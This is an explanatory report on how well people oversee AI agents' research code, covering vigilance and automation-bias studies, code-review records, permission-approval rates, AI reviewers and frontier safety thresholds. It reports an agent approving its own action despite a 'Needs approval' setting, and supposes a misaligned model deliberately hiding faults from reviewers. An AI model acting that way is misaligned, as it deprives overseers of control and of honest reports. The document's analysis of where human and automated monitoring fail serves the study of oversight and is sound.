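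Reviewing code is easier in some ways. The code stays on the screen, and the reviewer can reread a line or take a break, so the half-hour in Mackworth's experiment is not a limit on how long someone can review. Mackworth's task is closer to supervision, such as watching a dashboard of training runs all night for a rare sign of trouble.

### People overlook what they seldom see

In 2005 Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner gave people an artificial baggage-screening task and varied the share of bags that contained a target. When that share fell from 50% to 1%, the miss rate rose fourfold, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, a study of ways to make cancer screening more accurate. Psychologists call this increase the low-prevalence effect.

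Experts also miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe tested specialists who read mammograms (breast X-rays). The specialists missed 30% of the cancers when the scans were part of their ordinary clinical work, where cancer is rare, but only 12% of the same cancers in a test where cancer was common.

People also tend to miss particular targets that rarely appear. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a baggage-screening game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A code reviewer who finds ordinary bugs every week could stay good at finding them but overlook test questions in the training data, which might turn up once a year.

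One explanation for these misses is haste. When nearly every bag is safe, people get used to answering "nothing there" and do so too soon. In one laboratory experiment, searchers who could correct their last answer caught their own mistakes. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) instead attributes the misses mainly to wandering attention, based on 60 people who searched for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials. Letting reviewers change their answers helps those who answered too fast, but not those whose minds were elsewhere.

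The participants in these experiments searched pictures for things they had been told to look for, whereas a reviewer reads an argument or a program, often without knowing what kind of fault it might contain. Not knowing makes the reviewer's task harder, but reviewing also takes more thought than scanning an image, which may help hold the reviewer's attention. The fourfold figure therefore shouldn't be applied to code review. The direction of the effect is more likely to carry over, since it appears in trained professionals as well as students.

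### How better agents can make each fault likelier to pass

If people miss more of what they seldom see, an improvement in AI agents could make their reviewers worse. Suppose a company's agents used to put a serious fault in 10% of their changes, and reviewers missed 10% of those faults. The agents improve until only 1% of changes are faulty, but reviewers now miss 40% of the faults. For every 1,000 changes, all of them reviewed, the results are as follows:

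| | Earlier agents | Better agents |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty changes | 100 | 10 |
| Faults that reviewers stop | 90 | 6 |
| Faults that escape | 10 | 4 |
| Detection rate | 90% | 60% |
| Reviews for each fault stopped | 11 | 167 |

The company is better off, because escaped faults have fallen from 1% of changes to 0.4%. But each fault is now four times as likely to get past review, and reviewers catch only six faults in every 1,000 changes, down from 90.

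A manager could use these figures to argue for abolishing review. Without review, the better agents would introduce ten faults per 1,000 changes, the same number that escaped when careful people checked the earlier agents' work. If each review takes 45 minutes, the review time needed to stop one fault has also risen from about eight hours to 125.

The manager's argument assumes that the number of changes stays the same. If the agents produce eight times as many, 32 faults escape review in the time it used to take ten to escape. The total rises once output grows by more than a factor of two and a half. The argument also treats all faults alike. Better agents may stop making obvious errors first, so the remaining faults could be harder to find or do more damage. And if a misaligned model hides a fault on purpose, its good record on ordinary work is weak evidence of how often it will do so.

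Reviewers' records would also make the agents look better than they are. Rejections for serious faults fall from 90 to six, so the agents appear to have become 15 times as reliable, when they have actually become ten times as reliable. A company that used the number of rejections to decide how much review it needed would cut review too far, which could lower the detection rate and make the agents look even more reliable.

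### Relying on a machine that is usually right

It is sensible to check a machine somewhat less as it improves. Automation complacency means checking a machine less than its error rate warrants because it is usually right. Automation bias means following a machine's advice despite contrary evidence, or missing things the machine does not point out.

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed earlier experiments and found that complacency arises when people do several tasks at once and their manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. In a 1993 experiment, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had people steer a simulated aircraft and manage its fuel while an automated system watched the engines. People caught far fewer of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant than when it kept changing. When watching the system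 was their only job, they caught nearly all of the failures.

Most researchers who review agents' work also have their own projects, so their situation resembles the busy version of this experiment. Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in experts as well as novices, and concluded that simple practice does not eliminate it.

The clearest measurement of automation bias comes from a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, 27 radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked. They saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

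When the machine's suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience gave the right rating about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right 19.8% of the time, the moderately experienced 24.8% and the very experienced 45.5%, even though all of them had the scan in front of them. A reviewer is in a similar position when reading in an agent's summary that the training data and test questions don't overlap, because the reviewer could easily open the data and check.

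The experiment may overstate the problem for AI research. The assistant was wrong in 12 of 40 cases, so radiologists who used it for months might have learnt to distrust it. On the other hand, the radiologists in the experiment came to trust it after only ten correct suggestions, while a research agent may have been right hundreds of times.

Experience might protect reviewers more than Dratsch and colleagues' results suggest. In the 2025 experiment reported in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for bulging blood vessels in 20 brain scans, with and without AI. When the AI raised false alarms, inexperienced readers rated 23% of those scans as unremarkable, compared with 63% without AI. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable either way. However, each percentage is based on only 30 ratings.

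A senior AI researcher may resemble the very experienced readers when checking a familiar kind of experiment, but nobody has much experience with a training method that an agent has just invented.

### Skills may fade without practice

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a further problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate the parts of a job they know how to automate and leave the operator to monitor the machine and take over when it fails. Taking over requires more skill than routine operation, but the operator no longer gets the practice that maintains that skill. Bainbridge also observed that the first people to supervise an automated plant had learnt their skills by running it manually, which later operators would not have done. Many of today's AI researchers similarly learnt to find bugs by writing code themselves.

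The best-known recent evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to point out polyps. The centres used the AI only on certain days, so the researchers could compare examinations without it before and after its introduction. The 19 doctors had each performed over 2,000 colonoscopies. In the three months before the AI arrived, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of patients. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4% of the patients they examined without AI.

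The fall of six percentage points could be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 points, and AI may not be the only cause. The centres performed nearly twice as many colonoscopies in the second period, because Poland had suspended its screening programme and they took more patients from the waiting list. The doctors may have been rushed, or their patients may have differed from those in the first period. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

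Two other studies found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. The experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of patients before, 26.7% during and 27.2% after, with no statistically significant differences. The less experienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% while they had the AI. Their rate was 36.3% after the AI was removed, but once adjusted for differences between patients, it was no better or worse than at the start. Some of them did very few examinations in the last phase, so the study could have missed a small change.

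*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) analysed 4,712 patients at a Japanese centre that had put AI in half of its examination rooms. Over three years, doctors' detection rate in the rooms without AI did not decline.

Doctors who use AI therefore don't always lose their skills, and the evidence from Poland is too weak to show how often they do. AI may also erode skills less in colonoscopy than in research. During a colonoscopy, the AI marks spots on a screen while the doctor still steers the camera and studies the picture, so the doctor keeps practising. A researcher who delegates a whole experiment to an agent practises much less.

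### Learning a new tool with AI

Reviewers also need to learn new skills, because AI research keeps producing new tools. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested whether using AI hinders this learning. They recruited 52 developers who used Python, a common programming language, at least once a week but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. Each had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio. Half of them, chosen at random, could use a chat assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

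InfoQ (2026) reports that the developers with AI averaged 50% on the quiz, while those without it averaged 67%. The AI group was about two minutes faster, but that difference could have been due to chance. The gap in scores was widest on questions about debugging, the skill a reviewer most needs. Shen and Tamkin think it was widest there because the developers without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them on their own.

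Screen recordings revealed large differences in how people used the assistant:

| How the developer used AI | Developers | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then delegated | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
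| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked about the code | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

Developers who used the AI to understand the code scored about as well as those without AI, or better. But the groups are tiny and people chose their own approach, so the better scorers may have been more curious or more capable. Random assignment supports only the overall difference between 50% and 67%.

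The trial measured what people learnt in about half an hour, not whether experts forget what they already know, so in AI research it applies most directly to new staff and people learning new methods. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to harm learning more than a chat assistant does, because some participants learnt by working out what to ask, and people need to ask an agent fewer questions.

AI may also make people less willing to keep trying. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, 2026) reports randomised trials with 1,222 people on tasks that included mathematics and reading comprehension. People given AI did better while they had it, but once it was removed they did worse than participants who had not used it and were more likely to give up. Reviewers need persistence to find subtle faults in work that looks finished. However, the trials used short, general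 tasks, and a researcher whose career depends on the result has more reason to keep going.

### What helps, and how much

Telling reviewers to be careful is unlikely to help much. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias, and that this bias affects teams as well as individuals.

**Accountability** has had mixed results. In a laboratory experiment published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick told some participants that they would have to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. These participants showed less automation bias than the others. But Mosier and colleagues had found no significant effect in a similar simulator experiment with airline pilots two years earlier. Pilots who already felt accountable did check the automation more and make fewer errors, but this may only be because careful pilots tend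 to feel accountable. Putting a reviewer's name on an approval may therefore change little if the reviewer already feels responsible or doesn't expect anyone to ask about it.

**Planted test cases** have some support. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to reduce the low-prevalence effect, including making people slow down and having two people search together. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the only one that worked was inserting bursts of trials in which targets were common and telling people how they had done. Afterwards, people detected more rare targets but also raised more false alarms. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, planted cases did no better than having two people screen each scan. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, a 2026 study of planted cases, still describes the effect as stubborn.

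In the earlier example, the company could add 100 changes with seeded faults to every 1,000 real ones, which would bring the share of faulty changes back to 10%. Reviewing them would take 75 hours. If this restored the old detection rate, reviewers would stop nine real faults instead of six. Each extra fault stopped would take 25 hours of review, compared with the current 125 hours per fault. But detection probably wouldn't recover fully, and false alarms would take up more time. The laboratory results also suggest that reviewers should learn promptly which faults they missed, and the baggage game suggests varying the faults, since practice on one kind may not help with another.

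Rewards can also help people find rare targets. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people detected rare targets faster and more accurately when some targets carried larger rewards than others, but rarity still affected detection more than reward did. A company could give reviewers more credit for finding rare and serious faults, as long as it also counted false alarms.

Mackworth found that shorter sessions and rotation work well against fading attention. Rotation may also reduce complacency if people do some of the automated work themselves. In a 1996 study by Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, people who briefly did an automated monitoring task by hand were better at catching the automation's failures afterwards. A research team could have each reviewer regularly analyse an experiment from the raw logs, which would give them practice they wouldn't get from just taking turns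 on the review queue.

Another option is to make the automation's workings more visible. A presentation hosted by NASA proposes transparency as a way to help people respond when automation fails, while keeping the benefits of automation. A research agent could show which runs it left out and why, though this would not help a reviewer who has stopped checking.

To prevent skill loss, Bainbridge suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short time in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that was impractical. Researchers could set aside time to write and debug code without AI, but a company would have to check that they did. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. In the second, about a quarter still did, despite more explicit instructions. Shen and Tamkin then switched to another recruitment platform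 and used screen recordings to make sure participants followed the rule.

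## What has happened to human review as AI writes more of the code?

Software teams' tools record who reviewed each change, what they wrote and when they approved it. These records are more direct evidence of how people review code than experiments on pilots, radiologists and baggage screeners. Researchers have compared the records from before and after agents began writing much of the code.

### What code review achieved before agents

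In *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, Bacchelli and Bird (2013) studied review at Microsoft by watching and interviewing 17 staff, classifying 570 review comments, and surveying 165 managers and 873 programmers. Programmers most often gave finding defects as their main reason for reviewing code, but only 14% of the comments were about defects. Twice as many suggested improvements, such as making the code easier to read. Of the 78 comments about defects, 65 pointed out logic errors, mostly small ones, and five concerned security.

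The reviewers' main difficulty was understanding the change. Programmers said that finding defects took more understanding than any other purpose of review, and 91% said they needed longer for files they didn't know. Reviewers often asked the author in person why something had changed. That explanation is harder to get when an agent wrote the code, because the colleague who gave the agent its task may not know why it used one method rather than another.

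McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues (2014), in *The Impact of Code Review Coverage and Code Review Participation*, used records from three open-source projects to test whether more review goes with fewer defects after release. Coverage, the share of changes that were reviewed, helped to explain later defects in only two of four releases. In one release of Qt, a toolkit for building applications, 18% of the components whose changes had all been reviewed still had defects after release, compared with 23% of the other components, and the difference could have been due to chance.

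Reviewer participation seemed to matter more. In all three releases with enough data, components had more defects if people often approved changes without discussing them. In one Qt release, the model predicted five extra defects in a typical component if authors alone had approved at least 84% of its changes.

The link between review and defects did not hold up well in *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?* (Krutauz, Dey and colleagues, 2020), which reanalysed the Qt data and added data from Google's Chrome browser. The models fitted the defects just as well, or better, without any measures of review. The study also found that changes nobody discussed tended to be in files with a long history of defects, and that those files went on to have more, which may explain the earlier result.

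Even before AI agents wrote code, the amount of review recorded for a project did not reliably predict how many faults reached users. Review may still have caught many faults. Teams might review most carefully the code they expect to cause trouble, which could hide the benefit of review in the records.

### Open-source AI projects from 2024 to 2026

The closest public evidence on AI research comes from Bodkin and colleagues, who analysed code changes from 224 organisations on GitHub. They included every public repository from 179 AI developers and the AI-related repositories of 45 larger organisations. They compared the first quarter of 2024, before the agents they could detect were in use, with October 2025 to June 2026. A merged change counted as reviewed if someone other than its author formally reviewed it within eight weeks of its creation.

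Bodkin and colleagues looked for three signs of AI use: labels attached by tools such as Claude Code, accounts that belong to agents, and standard prefixes that some tools add to the names of working copies. They found at least one sign in 17% of the changes developers submitted in the second quarter of 2026. The true share must be higher, because some tools leave no label by default and some ways of merging erase the labels. The "non-AI" group therefore contains an unknown amount of AI-written code.

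The study put 42 accounts in a separate group because each had merged at least 300 changes in a single quarter. Such accounts use automation to submit changes in bulk, but the study selected them by volume alone and did not check whether they used AI.

| Type of change | Reviewed, early 2024 | Reviewed, June 2026 | Comments per 1,000 lines, early 2024 | Comments per 1,000 lines, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
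| No AI use detected | 77% | 79% | 4.0 | 1.8 |
| AI use detected | None found | 71% | None found | 1.4 |
| High-volume accounts | 49% | 20% | 1.8 | 0.8 |

The human review rate stayed near 80% for non-AI changes and was typically eight percentage points lower for AI changes. For high-volume accounts, the rate fell below 30%, partly because new projects entered the sample. In the 332 repositories that were active throughout, people still reviewed 44% of these accounts' changes in June 2026.

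The share of merged changes from high-volume accounts also rose, from 5% to 15%. Across all three groups, the share of merged changes with a human review fell from 76% in early 2024 to 69% in the second quarter of 2026. The number merged without human review rose from about 12,000 a quarter to about 45,500, partly because the sample had grown. Unreviewed code can therefore increase greatly even when the review rate for ordinary changes stays steady.

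**The gap in human review rates between AI and non-AI changes depends on how projects are weighted.** The table pools all changes, so a project that merges 1,000 counts ten times as much as one that merges 100. Bodkin and colleagues also averaged the projects' review rates, giving more weight to projects with more core contributors. That average was 78% for both AI and non-AI changes in June 2026.

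Suppose a project with ten contributors merges 900 AI changes and reviews 70% of them, while a project with 90 contributors merges 100 and reviews 80%. The pooled rate is 71%, but the rate weighted by contributors is 79%. The weighted rate describes the habits of the project where a typical contributor works. The pooled rate is the chance that a randomly chosen AI change was reviewed. It matters more to someone worried about faults, because each unreviewed change could contain one.

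### Do fewer comments mean less care?

Much of the fall in comments per thousand lines, which Bodkin and colleagues consider suggestive of reduced attention, comes from changes getting longer. The average reviewed non-AI change grew from about 370 lines to 600, and the average reviewed AI change in June 2026 had about 770. Comments per change fell by only a quarter, from about 1.45 in early 2024 to 1.1 in June 2026, whether or not the change showed signs of AI use.

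Even that quarter may have causes other than less careful review. The line counts include files that software generated or developers copied from elsewhere, which few people would comment on. Automated tools may now catch the formatting errors that human reviewers used to mention. Developers may also correct an agent's work in conversation before submitting it, which the records would not show.

However, longer changes take longer to read. McIntosh and colleagues counted a review as hasty if it covered more than 200 lines an hour. At 200 lines an hour, one quarter's code from the median regular contributor in the GitHub sample would have taken 31 hours to review in early 2024 and 89 hours in the second quarter of 2026. Unless projects nearly tripled the time they spend on review, people are either reading faster or leaving more code unread.

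### Other records point in different directions

Individual reviewers seem to get more lenient with agents as they gain experience. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of agents' code changes. From the first tenth of a person's reviews to the last, the approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points. Reviewers put 22% less effort into comments on specific lines, and changes took 3.5 times as long to get a review. The typical change did not get smaller, and approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell.

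*Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) also found that approval rose with experience after controlling for the date and the size of the change, though it rose for only 65% of reviewers. This is consistent with automation complacency, but reviewers may also have learnt which tasks to give an agent and how to describe them, in which case the later changes deserved approval more often.

Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found a trend that looks more reassuring. In mid-2025, over half of merged agent-written changes had no human review. By early 2026, that share had fallen close to the rate for human-written changes, about 14%. Both trends could be real, since teams might be reviewing more of their agents' changes but less closely.

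The result also depends on who counts as a reviewer. Agarwal and colleagues found that for 40.1% of agent-written changes, the only person who examined the work was the developer who had started the agent. Agent-written changes get more independent review than human-written ones if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, and less if not. Under Bodkin and colleagues' definition, the developer who requested the work can count as its reviewer if the agent submits it from its own account, but not if the developer submits it from a personal account. A team could therefore raise its review rate just by switching to an agent that submits work from its own account.

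The developer who set the task is in some ways well placed to check the result, because they know what they wanted. But if they forgot to ask the agent to remove test questions from the training data, they may also forget to check for them.

Studies of speed and discussion are also inconsistent. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) examined 33,596 agent-written changes. Projects merged 71.5% of them and closed 21.6% without merging, so people still reject many. The median time to a decision was at most an hour for changes from OpenAI's Codex, nine hours for those from the agent Devin, and 13 hours for those from GitHub's Copilot. These times include waiting, so they give only an upper limit on how long anyone spent reading.

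*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that agents' changes merge faster than people's, but that changes from four of the five agents it studied attract more comments. Agarwal and colleagues, however, found less discussion of agents' changes. They note that studies using largely the same data disagree even about whether agents' changes are larger or smaller than people's, depending on which agents and projects they include.

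None of these measures counts the faults that reviewers missed. If reviewers stay silent because the code is good, the changes that merge without comment should be better than the rest. Agarwal and colleagues cite two studies that examined whether code quality explains the silence and found no evidence that it does.

### How often people approve an agent's requests

Agents can also ask a person for permission during their work, for example before they run a command or change a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of these requests. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cites an earlier figure of 93%. Most requests are harmless, so even a careful user would approve nearly all of them. But users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, so they apparently still object when they have something substantial to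 judge.

Anthropic tested how vigilantly people review permission requests by hiring 1,053 professional testers, who knew only that they were in a coding study. Partway through each session, the software replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

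The testers worked in a test environment, where a mistake would have had little consequence for them, and people might take more care with their own code. Anthropic also published the results to support making the automated check its default. Still, a 5% refusal rate is very low for commands that were meant to look dangerous, and subtle faults in a training recipe would be harder to spot.

In the survey of software practitioners for *Let the Agent Do It?*, 47.7% believed that they read permission requests carefully, while 20.6% said they approve by default. One interviewee said, "There's no way that I can actually go through all the permission requests". A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* attributes the problem to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they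 approve.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling users' files and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had let the agent act without asking first. In 31, the agent's request for approval gave too little information, for instance by naming a script without showing what it would do. Since the sample contains only cases that went wrong, it can't show how often careless approval does harm.

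People approve fewer unsafe requests when they have better information. In the experiment reported in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), they approved 55% of unsafe requests when they saw a conventional prompt and 32.5% when they also saw a log of what the agent had already done. When the screen organised the same facts around the consequences, they still approved 24.2%, and this further drop could be due to chance. Approval of legitimate requests also fell, from 91.7% with the conventional prompt to 85.8% with the fullest screen. Much of what looks like carelessness may therefore be a lack of information, which a company can fix more easily than fatigue.

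An AI agent can act without a person's approval even when its settings require it. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) tested five commercial agents and found that Claude sometimes approved its own action when the user had selected "Needs approval". In one case it created an email draft without asking, and when the researchers asked why, it said it had inferred permission from their prompt. An inspector who relied on a company's settings would have counted that action as approved by a person.

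### What staff at AI companies say

The GitHub records cover open-source projects, and no AI company has published equivalent figures for its own research code, so outsiders have to rely on researchers' accounts. Daniel Selsam, the OpenAI researcher who wrote that he barely looks at raw code, also thinks that researchers are "losing the ability and the will to take true ownership" of research that models drive. Another OpenAI researcher, who posts under the name roon, wrote that staff have little choice but to ask one copy of the company's Astra model to read what another has produced. Roon recalled that "1-1.5 generations ago people were reading the code". Bodkin and colleagues quote both researchers.

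An Anthropic employee reported that it had been "~5 months since I last wrote any code myself", according to the company, which describes its engineers as directing and reviewing Claude's work. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, has described a series of steps by which organisations adopt AI. At the third step, automated reviews check the code and people intervene only for exceptions. At the fourth, Claude starts most of the agents itself. In July 2026 Cherny placed Anthropic on the third step and "pushing toward 4".

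OpenAI's *Harness engineering* says that, under a written policy for engineers working with Codex, "Humans may review pull requests, but aren't required to", and that agents now handle almost all review. Google's chief executive, by contrast, said in 2026 that AI generates 75% of the company's new code and that engineers approve it. That statement doesn't show how closely the engineers read the code.

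These statements come from people who chose to speak, and researchers who have stopped reading code may be more likely to post about it than those who still read it. The statements don't show how common the practice is, or whether the same people read changes to a safety test more carefully than changes to a plotting script. But these people work at the companies whose research matters most here, and they agree that reading code is becoming optional for at least some staff. These companies may therefore review less than the open-source projects do.

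### Can AI reviewers fill the gap?

One could argue that a change still gets reviewed if an AI model reads it, because AI reviewers can read every change and don't tire. In Anthropic's experiment, the automated check blocked dangerous commands at the same rate however long the session lasted. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged, serious harm that the user didn't ask for was also less common with the automated check (2.4%) than with manual approval (6.3%). But users chose between the two, so those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

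Faults in code are harder to find than dangerous commands. *CR-Bench-v2* (2026) tested AI reviewers on 584 changes with known defects, and the best caught about a third. Anthropic's reviewer would have caught about the same share of past bugs on claude.ai. The test may understate AI reviewers' ability because two of the three systems could not run the code. It may also overstate their ability because a model had first filtered out defects it classified as impossible to detect.

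An AI reviewer can also seem more thorough than it is, because most of its comments can be useful even when it misses most defects. By the benchmark's measure, users would find 78% of the comments from Google's Gemini Code Assist useful, but the tool caught only 8.1% of the known defects. The benchmark paper recommends using agents to help human reviewers, not to decide which code to merge.

Some faults get through even after the AI reviewer has noticed something wrong. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) gave three Claude 5.5 models patches that looked plausible but were wrong. In 163 reviews, the model named a specific concern about how the code would work but passed the patch anyway. In another 106, it raised no concern. A company could catch more faults by sending every such concern to a person, but that person would also receive more false alarms. Most of the false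 alarms in this study were about behaviour that the official, correct fix shared.

**Adding more AI reviewers helps only if they miss different faults.** Suppose each reviewer catches a third of faults. If they miss faults independently of each other, two reviewers would catch 56% and ten would catch 98%. If they all miss the same faults, ten would still catch only a third.

*Refute-or-Promote* (2026) describes an extreme case of shared error. More than 80 agents, including some assigned to attack the claim, all agreed that the encryption software OpenSSL had a security flaw that did not exist. If each agent had had an independent 10% chance of noticing the mistake, the odds of 80 agents all missing it would have been about one in 4,600. According to the paper, a single practical test, rather than better criticism, exposed the mistake. The agents raised a false alarm rather than missing a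 real fault, but a model reviewing code written by a copy of itself could share the author's misunderstanding in the same way. A company can reduce this risk by running the code and having a model from a different AI developer review it.

People can also miss the same things that automated checks miss. In Anthropic's experiment, the automated check missed 116 dangerous commands, and the testers refused only six of those (5%), compared with 13.6% overall. Having a tester review what the automated check let through would have raised the share of commands blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%.

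The argument for counting AI review is that a serious fault does the same damage whether a person or an AI fails to stop it. If an automated check catches far more faults than a tired person does, a rule that credits only human approval could lead a company to choose the worse safeguard. Agarwal and colleagues also note that automated review can direct people's attention to the changes that need it most, although a team can use the same tool to bypass people entirely.

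The case for keeping human review is that it does more than catch faults. It also keeps people informed about what their company is building and leaves the decision with someone who can be held accountable for it. Bodkin and colleagues add that nobody has yet shown that AI review is an adequate substitute for human understanding.

Both arguments are sound because they concern different questions. AI review should count in an estimate of how many faults reach the next model, but not in an estimate of how many faults people stop. The two estimates need to be kept separate because AI review changes which faults are left for people to find. Suppose agents' changes contain 30 serious faults and people working alone catch 15. The company adds an AI reviewer that catches ten, of which people would have caught eight. People now see only the other 20 faults and catch seven. The total number caught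 has risen from 15 to 17, but the human detection rate has fallen from 50% to 35%, even though people are reviewing as carefully as before.

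## What do companies' frontier safety policies measure?

A frontier safety policy is a company's published rules on which risks it tests its most capable models for, and what it does when a model reaches a limit. The evaluator METR introduced the idea in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* later counted twelve companies with such a policy. Most use capability thresholds, levels of model ability at which a company must add safeguards. Three leading companies have thresholds for automated AI research, so their policies are an obvious place to look for a limit on how much of it can go ahead unchecked.

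### Thresholds at five companies

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July 2026, sets a threshold for automated research that the company's models can cross in two ways. The models could become able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers, at up to five times the cost. Or AI progress could double in speed, plausibly because of automation, and look likely to accelerate further.

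Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, 2026) has separate levels for acceleration and full automation. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, April 2025) has High and Critical levels for what it calls AI self-improvement.

Meta's 2025 framework covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and xAI's covered malicious use and loss of control. Neither had a threshold for automated AI research, though either company may have added one since.

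| Company and version | Threshold | Evidence | What crossing it requires | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Models could replace the whole research staff at up to five times the cost, or AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly through automation | Capability tests, the pace of progress, staff surveys | Stronger security, logs of all critical development work, alignment assessments, risk reports with outside review | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
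| Google DeepMind, April 2026: acceleration | Use of the model has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past | Early-warning tests and the company's own data on its progress | Security level 3 (recommended), and a safety case before release or high-risk internal use | An "appropriate governance function" |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026: automation | The model can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at about the same cost | As above | Security level 4 (recommended), and the same safety case | As above |
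| OpenAI, April 2025: High | The model helps as much as giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant would have in 2024 | Capability tests | Stronger security | Company leaders, advised by a Safety Advisory Group |
| OpenAI, April 2025: Critical | The model is a superhuman research scientist, or produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | Capability tests and the pace of progress | A halt to development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | As above |
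| Meta, 2025 | None | | | |
| xAI, 2025 | None | | | |

Google DeepMind's acceleration level applies only once a model "has been used" to speed up progress, while Anthropic's also applies if the company expects a doubling. The phrase "any team" in Google DeepMind's automation level could mean one team or every team, and a model might meet the first reading years before the second.

Only OpenAI's Critical level calls for a halt to development, and it's unclear what would end the halt. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a forum critique, says the framework never defines the safeguards that would meet the Critical standard. It adds that outside bodies tested GPT-5.5's abilities in biology and cyberattacks, but that self-improvement was the only tracked category in the model's safety documentation without an outside evaluator, so OpenAI itself judged whether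 the limit had been reached.

Google DeepMind also judges itself. Its framework doesn't name the people who make up the "appropriate governance function", and *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the update, calls the new governance section thin.

### What counts as doubling progress

Anthropic counts progress as doubled if one year brings as much as two years would have at the baseline rate. If a normal year triples both the computing power used for training and the efficiency of the algorithms, the combined gain is ninefold. The threshold then requires two years' gain in one, or about 81-fold (9 × 9). Anthropic distinguishes this from doubling researchers' productivity, because twice the research effort doesn't necessarily produce twice the progress.

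The new rate has to be double both the rate that Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.

In its July 2026 update, Anthropic decided that AI would not cross the threshold by only making up for a slowdown in progress from other causes. For example, if a shortage of better chips would have halved the rate of progress but AI brought it back to its old speed, AI would have doubled the rate compared with a world without it. This would not count, because the trend might simply continue instead of accelerating. The threshold is meant to catch the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, and the company admits that it "has proven difficult to operationalize".

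In that imagined case, the result would be the same even if people had stopped reading the agents' work altogether. The other half of the threshold might still apply, but only if the models could replace the entire research staff.

It is hard to measure whether Anthropic has reached the doubling threshold in its policy. The best outside measurement is METR's October estimate of how much faster Anthropic's models are improving, but its confidence interval included figures well below and well above a doubling, so it can't establish whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold. Under the policy, Anthropic's own leaders decide whether it has.

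### Rules that companies dropped or loosened

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic added a threshold for AI research in October 2024 and split it in two in March 2025. The lower threshold was the ability to fully automate entry-level research work, and the higher was a dramatic acceleration of progress.

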